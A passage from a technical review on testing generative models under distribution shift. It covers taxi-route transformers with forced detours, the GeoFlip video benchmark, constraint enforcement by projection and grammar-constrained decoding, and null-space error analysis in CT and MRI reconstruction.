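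Nobody can write down the tangent directions for photographs. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq show that the leading Lyapunov vectors described earlier can estimate them with a moderate amount of computation, but only in models where those vectors are tangent to the data manifold. The estimates also come from the model under test, so they are least trustworthy on unfamiliar requests.

### Taxi routes with detours

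Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, one per intersection. The constraint was that a street had to lead in each chosen direction from the current intersection. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths through a map with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks.

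Given new pairs of origin and destination, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and nearly all of their turns were legal. Vafa and colleagues then imposed detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still allowed the taxi to reach its destination within the length limit. A detour is an answer-changing edit because the directions that were correct before it may no longer lead to the destination. The table shows the fraction of valid routes.

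| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The map and the constraint were the same for all models, so comparing the rows is a rough version of the familiarity test. Random walks, unlike shortest paths, contain many wandering routes like those that detours produce. But training set size confounds the comparison, since there were 91 million random walks, 31 million noisy shortest paths and only 2.9 million shortest paths. Model size can't explain the gap between the last two rows, because both models had 1.5 billion parameters.

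Vafa and colleagues also ran an answer-preserving test. Two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. The random-walk model treated the two routes differently in about half of the cases, although it almost always distinguished routes that led to different situations. The researchers concluded that its implicit map of the city was incoherent. The test counts a continuation as allowed if each turn has a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) instead uses adversarial sequences, partly to avoid relying on such thresholds.

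Later work casts doubt on the incoherent map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read the taxi's position from the random-walk model's internal states with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also read the correct shared intersection for all 94 of the failed route pairs they inspected from the answer-preserving test. Moving the destination farther away without changing the routes lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. The test had therefore penalised long, difficult continuations, even though the model's internal states encoded where both routes had ended.

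Detours had a similar effect. A single forced turn disturbed the model's internal position no more than one of its own turns did. But many forced turns in a row left the taxi far from its destination late in the ride. Among states visited under detours, 32.3% came after at least 40 turns with at least 20 still to go, compared with 0.4% in held-out rides like those in training. In such states, the signal for the current intersection was weaker, and interference from other intersections could lead to illegal turns. The constraint violations were real, but the distribution shift created by the test contributed to them.

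Under the harshest detours, which forced the least likely legal turn 75% of the time, 25.6% of 10,000 rides contained an illegal turn, and another 10.7% made only legal turns but stopped in the wrong place. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout the ride, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so a weak position signal explains at least part of the failure.

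Editing the model itself separated the two kinds of failure more clearly. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the network's representation of the direction to the destination, the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%, but about 99.5% of turns remained legal. Removing a random part of equal dimension left the success rate at 94%. In this model, following the constraint and reaching the right destination depend on partly separate mechanisms.

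Training choices also affect performance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that performance on the taxi task generally doesn't converge in one pass through the data, which is all the original study used. It trained for six passes and added an objective, predicting the network's next internal state. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, a smaller network completed 78.5% of the harshest detours when trained with this objective and 77.5% with ordinary training. Both versions did better than the original network, and the added objective seems to have made little difference.

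### Small changes of geometry that reverse the outcome

*GeoFlip Preview* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests video models with answer-changing edits. Its benchmark, GeoFlip, contains 482 pairs of simulated scenes. The two scenes in a pair share a text prompt and physical settings such as mass and friction, but a visible difference in geometry reverses the outcome. In one pair, an object stays on a table when it overhangs the edge by 0.39 metres and falls when it overhangs by 0.79 metres. A model receives the first frame of each scene and generates the rest of the video.

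In that example, the model Wan2.2 made the object fall in both scenes. This was wrong in the first scene but correct in the second, so a test using only the second would have missed the error. MiniMax-H3 made the opposite mistake with a chair, which stayed upright in both scenes although it should have tipped over when its legs were closer together.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested 16 models and scored the event in each video separately from the structure of the scene. A video fails on structure if, for example, a rigid object bends or a part disappears. These failures are constraint violations, whereas a structurally sound video of the wrong event is valid but wrong. The table gives four models' scores, averaged over tasks, on the 442 scenes common to all models.

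| Model | Correct event | Intact structure |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| LingBot-World-Fast | 26.7% | 60.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 23.1% | 48.3% |
| DynamiCrafter | 16.9% | 59.0% |

Wan2.2 had the highest event score of all 16 models. DynamiCrafter kept the scene intact far more often but rarely produced the right event, so a low violation rate would have been a poor measure of its correctness. Averaged over all models, scenes with pulleys had the highest event score of the six physical categories (30.1%) but the lowest structure score (23.9%).

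Ignoring the geometry can't fully explain the low event scores. On a task with two outcomes, a model that clearly showed the same outcome in every video would score 50%, because the score weights both outcomes equally. A score below 30% suggests that many videos showed some other event, reversed the two outcomes, or were too unclear to classify.

The results also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can read images, classified eight frames from each video. On a subset of 346 scenes, its event scores differed from those of a second judge, Claude Opus, by an average of 2.5 percentage points per model, but its structure scores differed by 15.1 points. DynamiCrafter's structure score was 57.6% with one judge and 21.0% with the other. The models ranked similarly under both judges, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single violation rate.

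That subset contains one video per model and scene, so it can't separate sampling noise from a response to the edit. A model that made objects fall in half of its videos at random would get both scenes right in a quarter of the pairs. LingBot correctly kept a stack of blocks standing in one scene and made it collapse in another where the top block had been moved by 0.182 metres, but a single success could be luck. Generating ten or twenty videos of each scene would show whether the probability of a collapse changes with the geometry.

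GeoFlip doesn't establish that shift causes the failures either. Both scenes in a pair come from the same renderer, so their general look should be about equally familiar. But an unfamiliar look could make a model fall back on a common outcome in both scenes, much as Kang and colleagues' models fell back on familiar speeds.

### When the edit creates the shift

The taxi results illustrate the most serious objection to perturbation tests. An edited input is usually more unusual than the original, so a test meant to exclude distribution shift may introduce it. If the model then fails, we can't tell whether it learned the wrong rule or learned the right one but failed to apply it to an unusual input. The circle model is an extreme case. Every angle from 0 to 180 degrees has its own point, so any change to the number that preserves the answer moves it outside the training range.

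One reply is to use only edits that stay on the data manifold. The same issue arises in feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes two ways to replace part of an input. A hard intervention inserts a reference value regardless of the other features. A conditional replacement uses only values that occur alongside the unchanged features.

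Suppose requests give the angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine, such as (0.8, 0.6). Replacing the first number with 0 gives (0, 0.6), which corresponds to no angle. A conditional replacement has to fit the sine, so it could only be 0.8 or −0.8, and both give a real request. This method can't separate features that always change together. If the sine is 1, for example, the cosine must be 0, so no other value can replace it. For images or proteins, researchers would also have to estimate which combinations are realistic, which may be as hard as the original modelling problem.

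Varying the size of the edit can also help separate the two sources. If the circle model's failure rate is 13% at 170 degrees, 17% at 190, 25% at 210 and 50% at 270, the steady rise outside the training range suggests that distribution shift is the cause. If failures instead jump after a small edit between two angles seen in training, shift is a poor explanation.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, turn this idea into a measure. They search for the smallest change to a dataset that raises a model's average loss to a chosen level:

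minimise D(Q, P) subject to E_Q[loss] ≥ r,

where P is the original data, Q the changed data, D the cost of the change and r the chosen loss. The cost has one part for altering examples and another for giving some examples more weight. Making the first part infinite allows only a new mix of familiar inputs, and making the second infinite allows only altered inputs. A developer can therefore find out which kind of shift a model tolerates less.

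Blanchet and colleagues developed the measure for predictors with a single correct label, such as models of income or Covid-19 mortality. Applying it to a generator would require a loss for each output. The measure also treats the correct label as fixed, so it assumes that no change to the input alters the correct answer. In GeoFlip, moving a block by 0.182 metres changes few pixels but reverses the outcome. The size of an edit is therefore a poor measure of how much the answer should change, and it may be an equally poor measure of unfamiliarity.

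Matched edits deal with this more directly. The developer pairs each edit that changes the answer with an equally unfamiliar one that doesn't. If the original request is for 10 degrees, requests for 370 and −190 degrees both lie 190 degrees outside the training range, but the correct answer stays at (0.98, 0.17) for 370 and becomes (−0.98, 0.17) for −190. Suppose the failure rate is 13% for the original request, 40% for 370 degrees and 60% for −190. Unfamiliarity alone then accounts for about 27 points of the rise, and the other 20 appear only when the answer changes.

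This calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that the two edits are equally unfamiliar. The second assumption could fail for a model trained only on positive numbers, where a negative number may be less familiar than a large one. Beckmann and colleagues used a similar control inside the taxi model. They replaced its internal position with that of another intersection next to the destination, and in 93% of 200 cases the model chose the turn that was correct from there. With randomly chosen intersections, the rate was 8%, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result. For GeoFlip, a comparable control would move the block by the same distance in a direction that keeps the stack stable.

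A reference method can show whether the edited task still has a definite answer. A program with the true map completes every taxi route despite the detours, and a physics simulation gives both outcomes for each GeoFlip pair. But these references are little help in judging difficulty, because an edit could make the task much harder to learn without affecting the map or the simulator. A copy of the model trained on edited inputs would be a better reference. If the copy follows the edits and the original doesn't, the original's training data are the likely cause. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long rides that are still far from their destination to the taxi model's training data, which would also test their explanation directly.

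## What enforcing a constraint repairs and what it conceals

Developers usually enforce a constraint because they need valid outputs. A program that reads JSON will fail on a missing bracket, whatever caused the error. But enforcement can bring the violation rate to zero without giving the model any new information about the input, so a low violation rate after enforcement is weak evidence that the outputs are correct.

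### Where the constraint enters

A model that generates points on the unit circle could satisfy its constraint by construction. The network would produce an angle θ, and a fixed formula would return (cos θ, sin θ), so even wrong outputs would lie on the circle. *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (Keegan and Ruthotto, 2026) describes diffusion models that similarly stay on a curved surface throughout generation. Such models are hard to derive for a general constraint and can take a lot of computation to train and run.

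Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as the average of (x₁² + x₂² − 1)² over the model's outputs. This encourages valid outputs but doesn't guarantee them, because a small violation can lower the total loss if it improves the fit enough elsewhere.

Developers can also leave training alone and intervene during sampling. Guidance adds a small push towards the valid set at each denoising step, which requires a measure of violation that has a gradient. Projection moves the sample all the way to the nearest valid point. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) projects after every denoising step, and *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) writes one such step as

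xₜ₋₁ = Π(xₜ + (βₜ/2) s(xₜ) + √βₜ z),

where s is the learned score, βₜ sets the step size, z is new Gaussian noise and Π returns the nearest valid point. Suppose the circle model is at (0.6, 0.8), βₜ is 0.02, the score is (−10, 5) and the noise is (1, 1).

1. Following the score moves the sample to (0.50, 0.85).
2. Adding the noise moves it to about (0.64, 0.99), which is 1.18 from the centre.
3. Dividing by 1.18 returns it to the circle, at about (0.54, 0.84).

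Early in generation, this forces a sample onto the circle, whereas training examples with the same amount of noise would be scattered around it. The network then has to work from states unlike those in training. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) instead predicts a clean output, projects it, and adds noise again before continuing, which should keep the states closer to those in training.

Some models need a different kind of projection. *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a rule about images has no direct equivalent in the compressed space where latent diffusion runs, and adapts projection to work there. For models that generate discrete symbols, *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) projects the symbols' probabilities instead of the symbols.

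The simplest method projects only the finished output. Energy minimisation of a predicted drug pose, covered in the section on protein–ligand structure prediction, is a similar repair.

### Adding noise only in normal directions

Ordinary generators have numerical trouble with data that lie exactly on a surface. A diffusion model's score grows without limit near the surface, and a normalizing flow must map a full-dimensional Gaussian onto a set with no volume. A common fix is to add a little noise to the training data in every direction. Projecting the samples back onto the surface then removes the noise in the normal directions but leaves it in the tangent directions, which distorts the distribution.

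Keegan and Ruthotto avoid this by adding noise only in the normal directions:

1. Write the constraint as h(x) = 0 and compute the derivatives of h at each training example. Their gradients span the normal directions.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ along those directions.
3. Train an ordinary diffusion model or flow on the noisy examples.
4. Generate samples and project each one onto the surface.

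On the circle, the training point (0, 1) might become (0, 1.05), which projects back to (0, 1).

If the constraint is linear, the valid set is flat, and the nearest valid point to a noisy example is the original example, however large the noise. If a generator learned the noisy distribution perfectly, projecting its samples onto the valid set would therefore reproduce the original distribution exactly.

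On a curved surface, large noise can move an example closer to a different valid point than to the original. On the unit circle, for example, noise that moves (0, 1) inward by 1.2 puts it at (0, −0.2), which projects to (0, −1). The relevant distance is the reach, the largest distance from the surface within which every point has a single nearest valid point. The unit circle has a reach of 1 because its centre is equally far from every point on it.

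Keegan and Ruthotto bound the resulting error in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is at most

2^(k/2) · exp(−r²/(4σ²)),

where k is the number of normal directions and r is any radius smaller than the reach. The proof pairs each original point with the point that comes back after noise and projection. The two can differ only if the noise is at least r long, and the formula bounds the chance of that. For the circle with σ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.52, although only 2.3% of points actually switch sides. With σ = 0.1, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

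Both results assume a perfectly trained generator, and the experiments suggest that training error matters more than the projection. The table gives the total variation distance from the real data after projection, for points on a plane and on a sphere with σ = 0.05. RealNVP, like Glow, is a normalizing flow.

| Generator and surface | No added noise | Noise in every direction | Normal noise only |
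|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, plane | 0.167 | 0.254 | 0.181 |
| Diffusion, sphere | 0.184 | 0.264 | 0.179 |
| RealNVP, plane | 0.166 | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| RealNVP, sphere | 0.538 | 0.590 | 0.216 |
| Glow, plane | 0.206 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Glow, sphere | 0.227 | 0.319 | 0.226 |

Recovery is exact in theory for the plane, yet ordinary diffusion followed by projection did slightly better there. Adding noise normal to the plane improved the flows a lot, but adding noise in every direction helped them just as much. Normal noise had its clearest advantage with RealNVP on the sphere.

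Results on harder data were also mixed. For images of digits whose pixel values must sum to 100, normal noise gave a more accurate mix of digits than ordinary diffusion with projection, but its images were about twice as far from real ones in a network's feature space. For protein backbone fragments with fixed bond lengths and angles, projecting at every step covered more of the real data (0.36, compared with 0.22 for normal noise), but it took 270 seconds instead of 5.6 and scored worst on a second measure of fidelity.

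In a test on the curved surface of a rabbit model, ordinary diffusion without projection matched the data more closely than the new method did (0.309 compared with 0.347), even though it often produced points off the surface. A good match to the data distribution therefore doesn't show that samples satisfy the constraint, which has to be checked separately.

### How masking changes probabilities

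Language models produce tokens one at a time, so developers can block an invalid continuation before the model produces it. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the text so far at each step and lists the tokens that could still lead to a valid text. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the probabilities of the listed tokens to sum to one, and picks the next token from them.

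Every completed text then obeys the grammar, but its probability may be far from the one the model would give it if choosing only among valid texts. Suppose a form accepts only "San Marino" or "New Delhi", and each word is one token. The model starts with "San" 60% of the time and "New" 40% of the time. After "San", it gives "Francisco" 95% and "Marino" 5%. After "New", it gives "York" and "Delhi" 50% each.

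| Output | Model alone | Conditioned on validity | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| San Marino | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| New York | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Conditioning keeps the valid outputs and divides their probabilities by their total, 0.23. New Delhi remains 6.7 times as likely as San Marino, and *AdapTrack* (2025) aims to preserve such ratios. Masking makes San Marino more likely than New Delhi. The mask allows both "New" and "San" as first words because each can lead to a valid name, but once the model has picked "San", it has to continue with "Marino".

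Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the correction. The probability of each next token should be proportional to

P(token | text so far) × c,

where c is the probability that the unmasked model would go on to complete a valid text after that token. In the example, c is 0.05 for "San" and 0.5 for "New", so the weights are 0.03 and 0.20. Masking treats every c above zero as 1.

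The distortion can stop a model from following its instructions. Park and colleagues prompted the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under this constraint, only about 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because every string that started with 0 had to become 00000.

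Computing c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Rejection sampling avoids this by generating texts without a mask and discarding the invalid ones, but it can take far too long when valid texts are rare. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removes after each beginning, and uses this record to lower its estimates of c for later samples. The estimates converge to the correct values.

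ASAp can converge slowly. After 2,000 samples per problem, it was closer to the target than masking was on two sets of programming problems, but it had barely improved on some individual problems. It produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on problems with bit operations, but 73% less often on problems with text strings. Park and colleagues link the difference to slower convergence on the string problems. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes ASAp as inefficient for this reason and proposes a Markov chain Monte Carlo method instead.

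In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate c with a small model trained in advance. They generate 1,000 texts without a mask and record the parser's state at each token and whether the finished text was valid. The small model learns to predict validity from that state and the next token. With logistic regression as the small model, the method matched or beat masking on 12 of 14 grammars, measured by divergence from the language model's own distribution over valid texts. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp had only 100 samples per grammar, though, far fewer than the thousands it can need. The method's results were less consistent on four database queries, and masking was best on one of them.

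Özgü and colleagues didn't measure whether the outputs were correct. Restoring the model's own probabilities helps only if the model gives correct answers higher probability, which it may not do for unfamiliar requests. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask in place and rewards it for good complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that the grammar turns into bad answers.

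### What a repair diagnoses

As in the repair test from the previous section, if enforcing the constraint makes a violating output correct, this suggests that the missing constraint caused the error. An output that becomes valid but is still wrong suggests another fault, possibly distribution shift.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on writing configuration files in TOML, a simple text format, with and without a complete grammar for it. A file counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

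| Model | Valid, no grammar | Valid, grammar | Correct, no grammar | Correct, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 58.9% | 87.2% | 31.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 89.8% | 93.4% | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-Next, 80 billion | 91.7% | 91.9% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

(Validity stayed below 100% because some outputs ran out of time or tokens and the grammar could not rule out duplicate keys.)

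For the smallest model, the grammar made another 28 of every 100 files valid and another 17 correct, so syntax was a large part of its problem. But the share of files that were valid but wrong also rose, from 28% to 39%. For the largest model, the grammar changed almost nothing, and about 29% of its files were valid but wrong with or without it. Some of those errors may only reflect the strict scoring, and we can't tell how many came from unfamiliar requests because the experiment didn't vary familiarity.

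A repair can also fail because of the constraint itself. When Biagiola and colleagues changed the grammar to forbid the space that TOML allows before an equals sign, the largest model's share of correct files fell from 62.5% to 1.9%. Nearly all of its outputs hit the time or token limit. The space doesn't affect a file's content, but the model apparently had great difficulty generating files without it.

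An incomplete constraint can create valid but wrong outputs. Biagiola and colleagues tested a decoder that enforces types in TypeScript programs but doesn't allow calls to functions defined later in the file. In one task, a model was about to call its own function isPalindrome before defining it. The decoder blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, a built-in function that tests for something else. The program passed the type check but gave wrong answers. Without the decoder, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the decoder's checker rejected 982 of them.

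Masking and projection can introduce errors of their own, so rejection sampling gives a cleaner diagnosis when there is enough compute for it. With the invented failure rates from the previous section, discarding the outputs that violate the constraint leaves 92 of every 100 for familiar requests, of which 5 are wrong (5.4%), and 80 of every 100 for new requests, of which 30 are wrong (37.5%). Violations can't explain that gap, because none remain. That section's familiarity test could then show whether distribution shift explains it.

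### When a repair hides the warning

Suppose the circle model returns (0.3, 0.4) for a request of 270 degrees. A constraint check would flag this point because it is only 0.5 from the centre. Projection moves it to (0.6, 0.8), which lies on the circle at 53 degrees, 143 degrees from the correct answer. The output now satisfies the constraint, but its angle is as wrong as before, and anyone who sees only the projected point can't see that the original was off the circle, which was the only visible sign of the error.

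Violations can be a sign that an input is unfamiliar to the model. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on puzzles and physical tasks, using both abstract drawings and realistic images as inputs. The abstract inputs, which are probably less like the models' training data, more often led to videos that collapsed or broke the rules. Repairing such videos automatically would remove evidence that the input was unfamiliar.

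A developer can measure and record the violation before repairing it. For projection, the measurement can be the distance from the original output to the valid set. If the method projects at every step, the developer can record how far each projection moved the sample, or generate some samples without projection for comparison.

For masked language models, the record can let the developer estimate the original violation rate from masked outputs alone. At each step, the developer saves the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens before masking, then multiplies these totals over the whole output. In the earlier example, the product is 0.05 for San Marino and 0.5 for New Delhi, which the masked model produces with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average product is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23, which is exactly the probability that the unmasked model would produce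 a valid name, so the original violation rate is 77%. Resampling the outputs in proportion to their products would also undo the distortion. For long texts, the products can vary so much that both the estimate and the resampling require very many samples.

A model that is valid by construction produces no constraint violations that could reveal distribution shift. If the network outputs only an angle, every output is on the circle, and the developer has to look for shift in other ways, such as by measuring disagreement within an ensemble.

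A complete record of violations preserves the warning, but a single violation is still weak evidence that a request is unfamiliar. If 8% of familiar requests and 20% of unfamiliar ones led to violations, using a single violation to identify unfamiliar requests would give an AUROC of only 0.56. A rise in the violation rate over many requests is more useful, provided the developer also checks whether the new requests are harder.

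### Remedies for shift

The remedies that address shift directly are new training data, adaptation and abstention. The table compares new data with repair for the circle model at 270 degrees, using the invented failure rates from the previous section. The last row assumes that the retrained model's violations at 270 degrees are as easy to repair as those at 90.

| Remedy | Failure rate at 270° |
|---|---|
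| None | 50% |
| Repair the outputs | 46% |
| Add training examples from all angles | 13% |
| Add the examples and repair the outputs | 6% |

New data help only if they cover what was missing. In experiments by He and colleagues, fine-tuning video models on large amounts of abstract synthetic data also improved their performance on realistic tasks, but the gains depended on how well the data covered the skills the tasks required. Kang and colleagues' video models gained little from more examples in the same range of speeds. In medical imaging, another option is to collect more measurements of the same patient, as the section on image reconstruction explains.

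Adaptation changes the input to suit the model, or the model to suit the input. A request for 450 degrees is outside the circle model's training range, but subtracting 360 gives an equivalent request for 90, which is inside it. No such conversion exists for 270 degrees, so the developer would have to change the model. Unlabelled requests aren't enough to do that, because a list of new angles doesn't show whether the rule is (cos c, sin c) or (cos c, |sin c|).

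Examples of valid outputs aren't enough to fix errors caused by distribution shift; developers also need some information about which answers are correct. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on programming tasks and rewarded it only for passing the decoder's type check. When the model generated programs without the decoder, the share that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9% on one benchmark, but the share that passed all tests fell from 35.7% to 32.8%.

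Abstention, in which the system declines to answer, needs no correct answers but can lose good outputs. If the circle model refused every request for 270 degrees, it would avoid all of its failures but lose the half of its outputs that were correct. Refusing only when an output violates the constraint would lose no correct outputs, but it would catch just 20 of every 50 failures. The other 30 are valid but wrong, so catching them would require a detector that checks more than the constraint.

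## Image reconstruction, where the error splits exactly

A CT scanner records how strongly a body absorbs X-rays from different angles, and a computer works out an image that fits those readings. Using fewer angles lowers the radiation dose, but once there are fewer readings than pixels, many images fit equally well. The same problem arises in MRI, where each measurement is slow and hospitals take fewer to save time. A generative model trained on earlier scans can produce a plausible image that fits the readings.

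For many scanners, a good approximation is

y = Ax + n,

where x lists the pixel values of the true image, the matrix A describes the scanner, n is noise and y is the measurements. The model's input is y and its output is a reconstruction x̂. The structural constraint is that Ax̂ must agree with y to within the noise.

A diffusion model can do this even if its training set contained only images and no measurements. At each step, the sampler follows

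∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x).

The first term is the ordinary score, which pulls the reconstruction towards images like those in training, and the second pulls it towards images that fit the measurements. The first term determines whatever the measurements leave open.

### Splitting the error

The changes to an image that leave its measurements unchanged form the null space of A. In MRI, the scanner measures spatial frequencies, so the null space consists of images made up entirely of the frequencies that the scanner skipped.

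Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, proposed mapping the error inside and outside the null space separately. Let A⁺ be the pseudoinverse of A, which turns measurements into the smallest image that fits them as closely as possible. The matrix P = A⁺A then keeps the part of an image that the measurements can see and removes the rest. The error e = x̂ − x splits into

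e = Pe + (I − P)e.

The first part of the error affects the measurements, and the second lies in the null space. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error.

We can check the first part without knowing the true image. Since Ax̂ − y = Ae − n,

Pe = A⁺(Ax̂ − y) + A⁺n.

The first term on the right uses only known quantities, and the second depends on the noise. If the first term is larger than the noise could produce, the reconstruction violates the measurement constraint. The null-space part has no similar formula and can't be computed without the true image, because y contains no direct information about it.

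Suppose an image has two pixels with true values (3, 1), and a noiseless scanner measures only their sum, 4. The null space contains every change that raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. The part of an error that affects the sum is the average of the two pixel errors, applied to both pixels.

| Reconstruction | Sum | Error | Measurement part | Null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
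| (2, 2) | 4 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| (3, 2) | 5 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 4 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The reconstruction (3, 2) violates the constraint but is closer to the truth than (2, 2), which satisfies it. Their errors have lengths 1 and 1.41. Projecting (3, 2) onto the images that sum to 4 gives the last row. The projection removes the entire measurement part of the error and leaves the null-space part unchanged.

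The split separates errors by whether the measurements can detect them, not by their cause. A network that doesn't enforce the constraint may make errors in both parts when it reconstructs an image of a patient unlike those in its training data. If a developer then enforces the constraint, only the null-space part remains.

### Noise and weak measurements

If noise raises the measured sum to 4.6, the true image misses it by 0.6. A reconstruction that fits the measurement exactly, such as (2.3, 2.3), also fits the noise, and its error has a measurement part of (0.3, 0.3). The constraint therefore needs a tolerance. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) calls a reconstruction consistent if it differs from the measurements by no more than the noise could explain.

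Noise can also make measurements useless for directions outside the null space. Suppose the scanner makes a second measurement, equal to 0.01 times the difference between the pixels. The null space now contains only the zero vector, but noise of 0.5 in that reading would change the estimated difference by 50, so the reading is useless. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a generalised null space, which includes directions that A shrinks below a chosen threshold. The split is still exact, but it depends on that choice.

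The split also assumes that A describes the scanner correctly. Bhadra and colleagues simulated an error in A by disturbing the phase of their MRI measurements. A false structure appeared in the images from all three reconstruction methods, but not in the maps of significant null-space errors. The phase error caused the structure, rather than wrong assumptions about anatomy, so training a model on more patients would not have removed it.

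### One null-space error, two possible causes

A model trained only on images with two equal pixels could produce the reconstruction (2, 2). The true image, (3, 1), is then unlike any image in the training data. The measurement is still within the training distribution, because (2, 2) also gives a sum of 4, so this is a case of concept shift.

The same reconstruction could also come from a model trained on equal numbers of (3, 1) and (1, 3) images. Both sum to 4, so a model that minimises squared error returns their average, (2, 2). The null-space error is again (−1, 1), but copies of the true image, (3, 1), made up half of the training set. A model that sampled instead would return (3, 1) or (1, 3) and be wrong half of the time.

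More training data can't remove this second kind of error. If two valid images x and x′ both fit the measurements, any single reconstruction differs from one of them by at least half the distance between x and x′. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), that minimum is 1.41. Iagaru and colleagues apply this bound to the two most distant valid images that fit the measurements and show that it holds for every reconstruction method.

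They also estimate the bound by searching a dataset for images that fit the same measurement. This estimate may be too low, but never too high, because the dataset may lack the two matching images that are farthest apart. The search may also give no estimate, since it rarely found any matching images in the raw data from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much this ambiguity matters. Iagaru and colleagues trained a network to sharpen low-resolution images, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. They did this three times, with noise of size 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The most similar low-resolution images in the dataset were 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so noise could make different digits indistinguishable.

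The first 100 test reconstructions were almost perfect without noise, including those of the three missing digits. With noise, some reconstructions contained false details that still fitted the measurements, and these were more common and more severe at the higher noise level. The missing digits may have contributed to those errors, but alone they caused none when the measurements determined the answer.

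### Comparing familiar and shifted scans

To attribute null-space errors to shift, we need to compare the errors on images that resemble the training data and images that don't, using the same scanner settings. Bhadra and colleagues made this comparison with a simulated MRI scanner that kept a third of the measurements. They trained a U-Net, a network that returns a single image, on 2,500 brain scans of adults, then tested it on 69 similar scans and on 69 scans from a study of children with epilepsy who had undergone brain surgery.

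The two reference methods, total variation and deep image prior, were not trained on earlier scans. Total variation favours images with few abrupt changes, and deep image prior fits an untrained network to each scan. The table gives each method's median structural similarity to the true image, where 1 is a perfect match, in the regions where that method had its largest connected null-space errors.

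| Method | Adult scans | Children's scans |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's score fell by 0.09 while the scores of the two reference methods rose slightly, so the children's scans don't seem to have been harder in general. Subtracting the reference methods' changes leaves a drop of 0.11 to 0.12 attributable to the U-Net's training data. Even with its lower score, the U-Net did about as well as the reference methods.

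This comparison has two weaknesses. The regions differ between methods, so the methods were not scored on the same pixels. The children's scans also came from different scanners, so we can't tell whether age, surgery or equipment mattered most.

### Ambiguity and noise in the null space

A model that draws several reconstructions for one measurement can show how uncertain it is about the null-space part. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, split this uncertainty in two. For the two-pixel image, let s be the sum of the pixels and d their difference. Then

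Var(d | y) = E[Var(d | s)] + Var(E[d | s]),

where the outer average and variance run over the values of s that are plausible given y. The first term is intrinsic ambiguity, which would remain even if we knew s exactly. The second arises because noise leaves s uncertain, and the model uses s to guess d.

Suppose that, among training images with a given sum s, d averages s/2 and has a variance of 1. If the noise leaves s with a variance of 2, the total variance of d is 1 + (½)² × 2 = 1.5. Measuring the sum many more times would bring the total variance close to 1, but not below 1.

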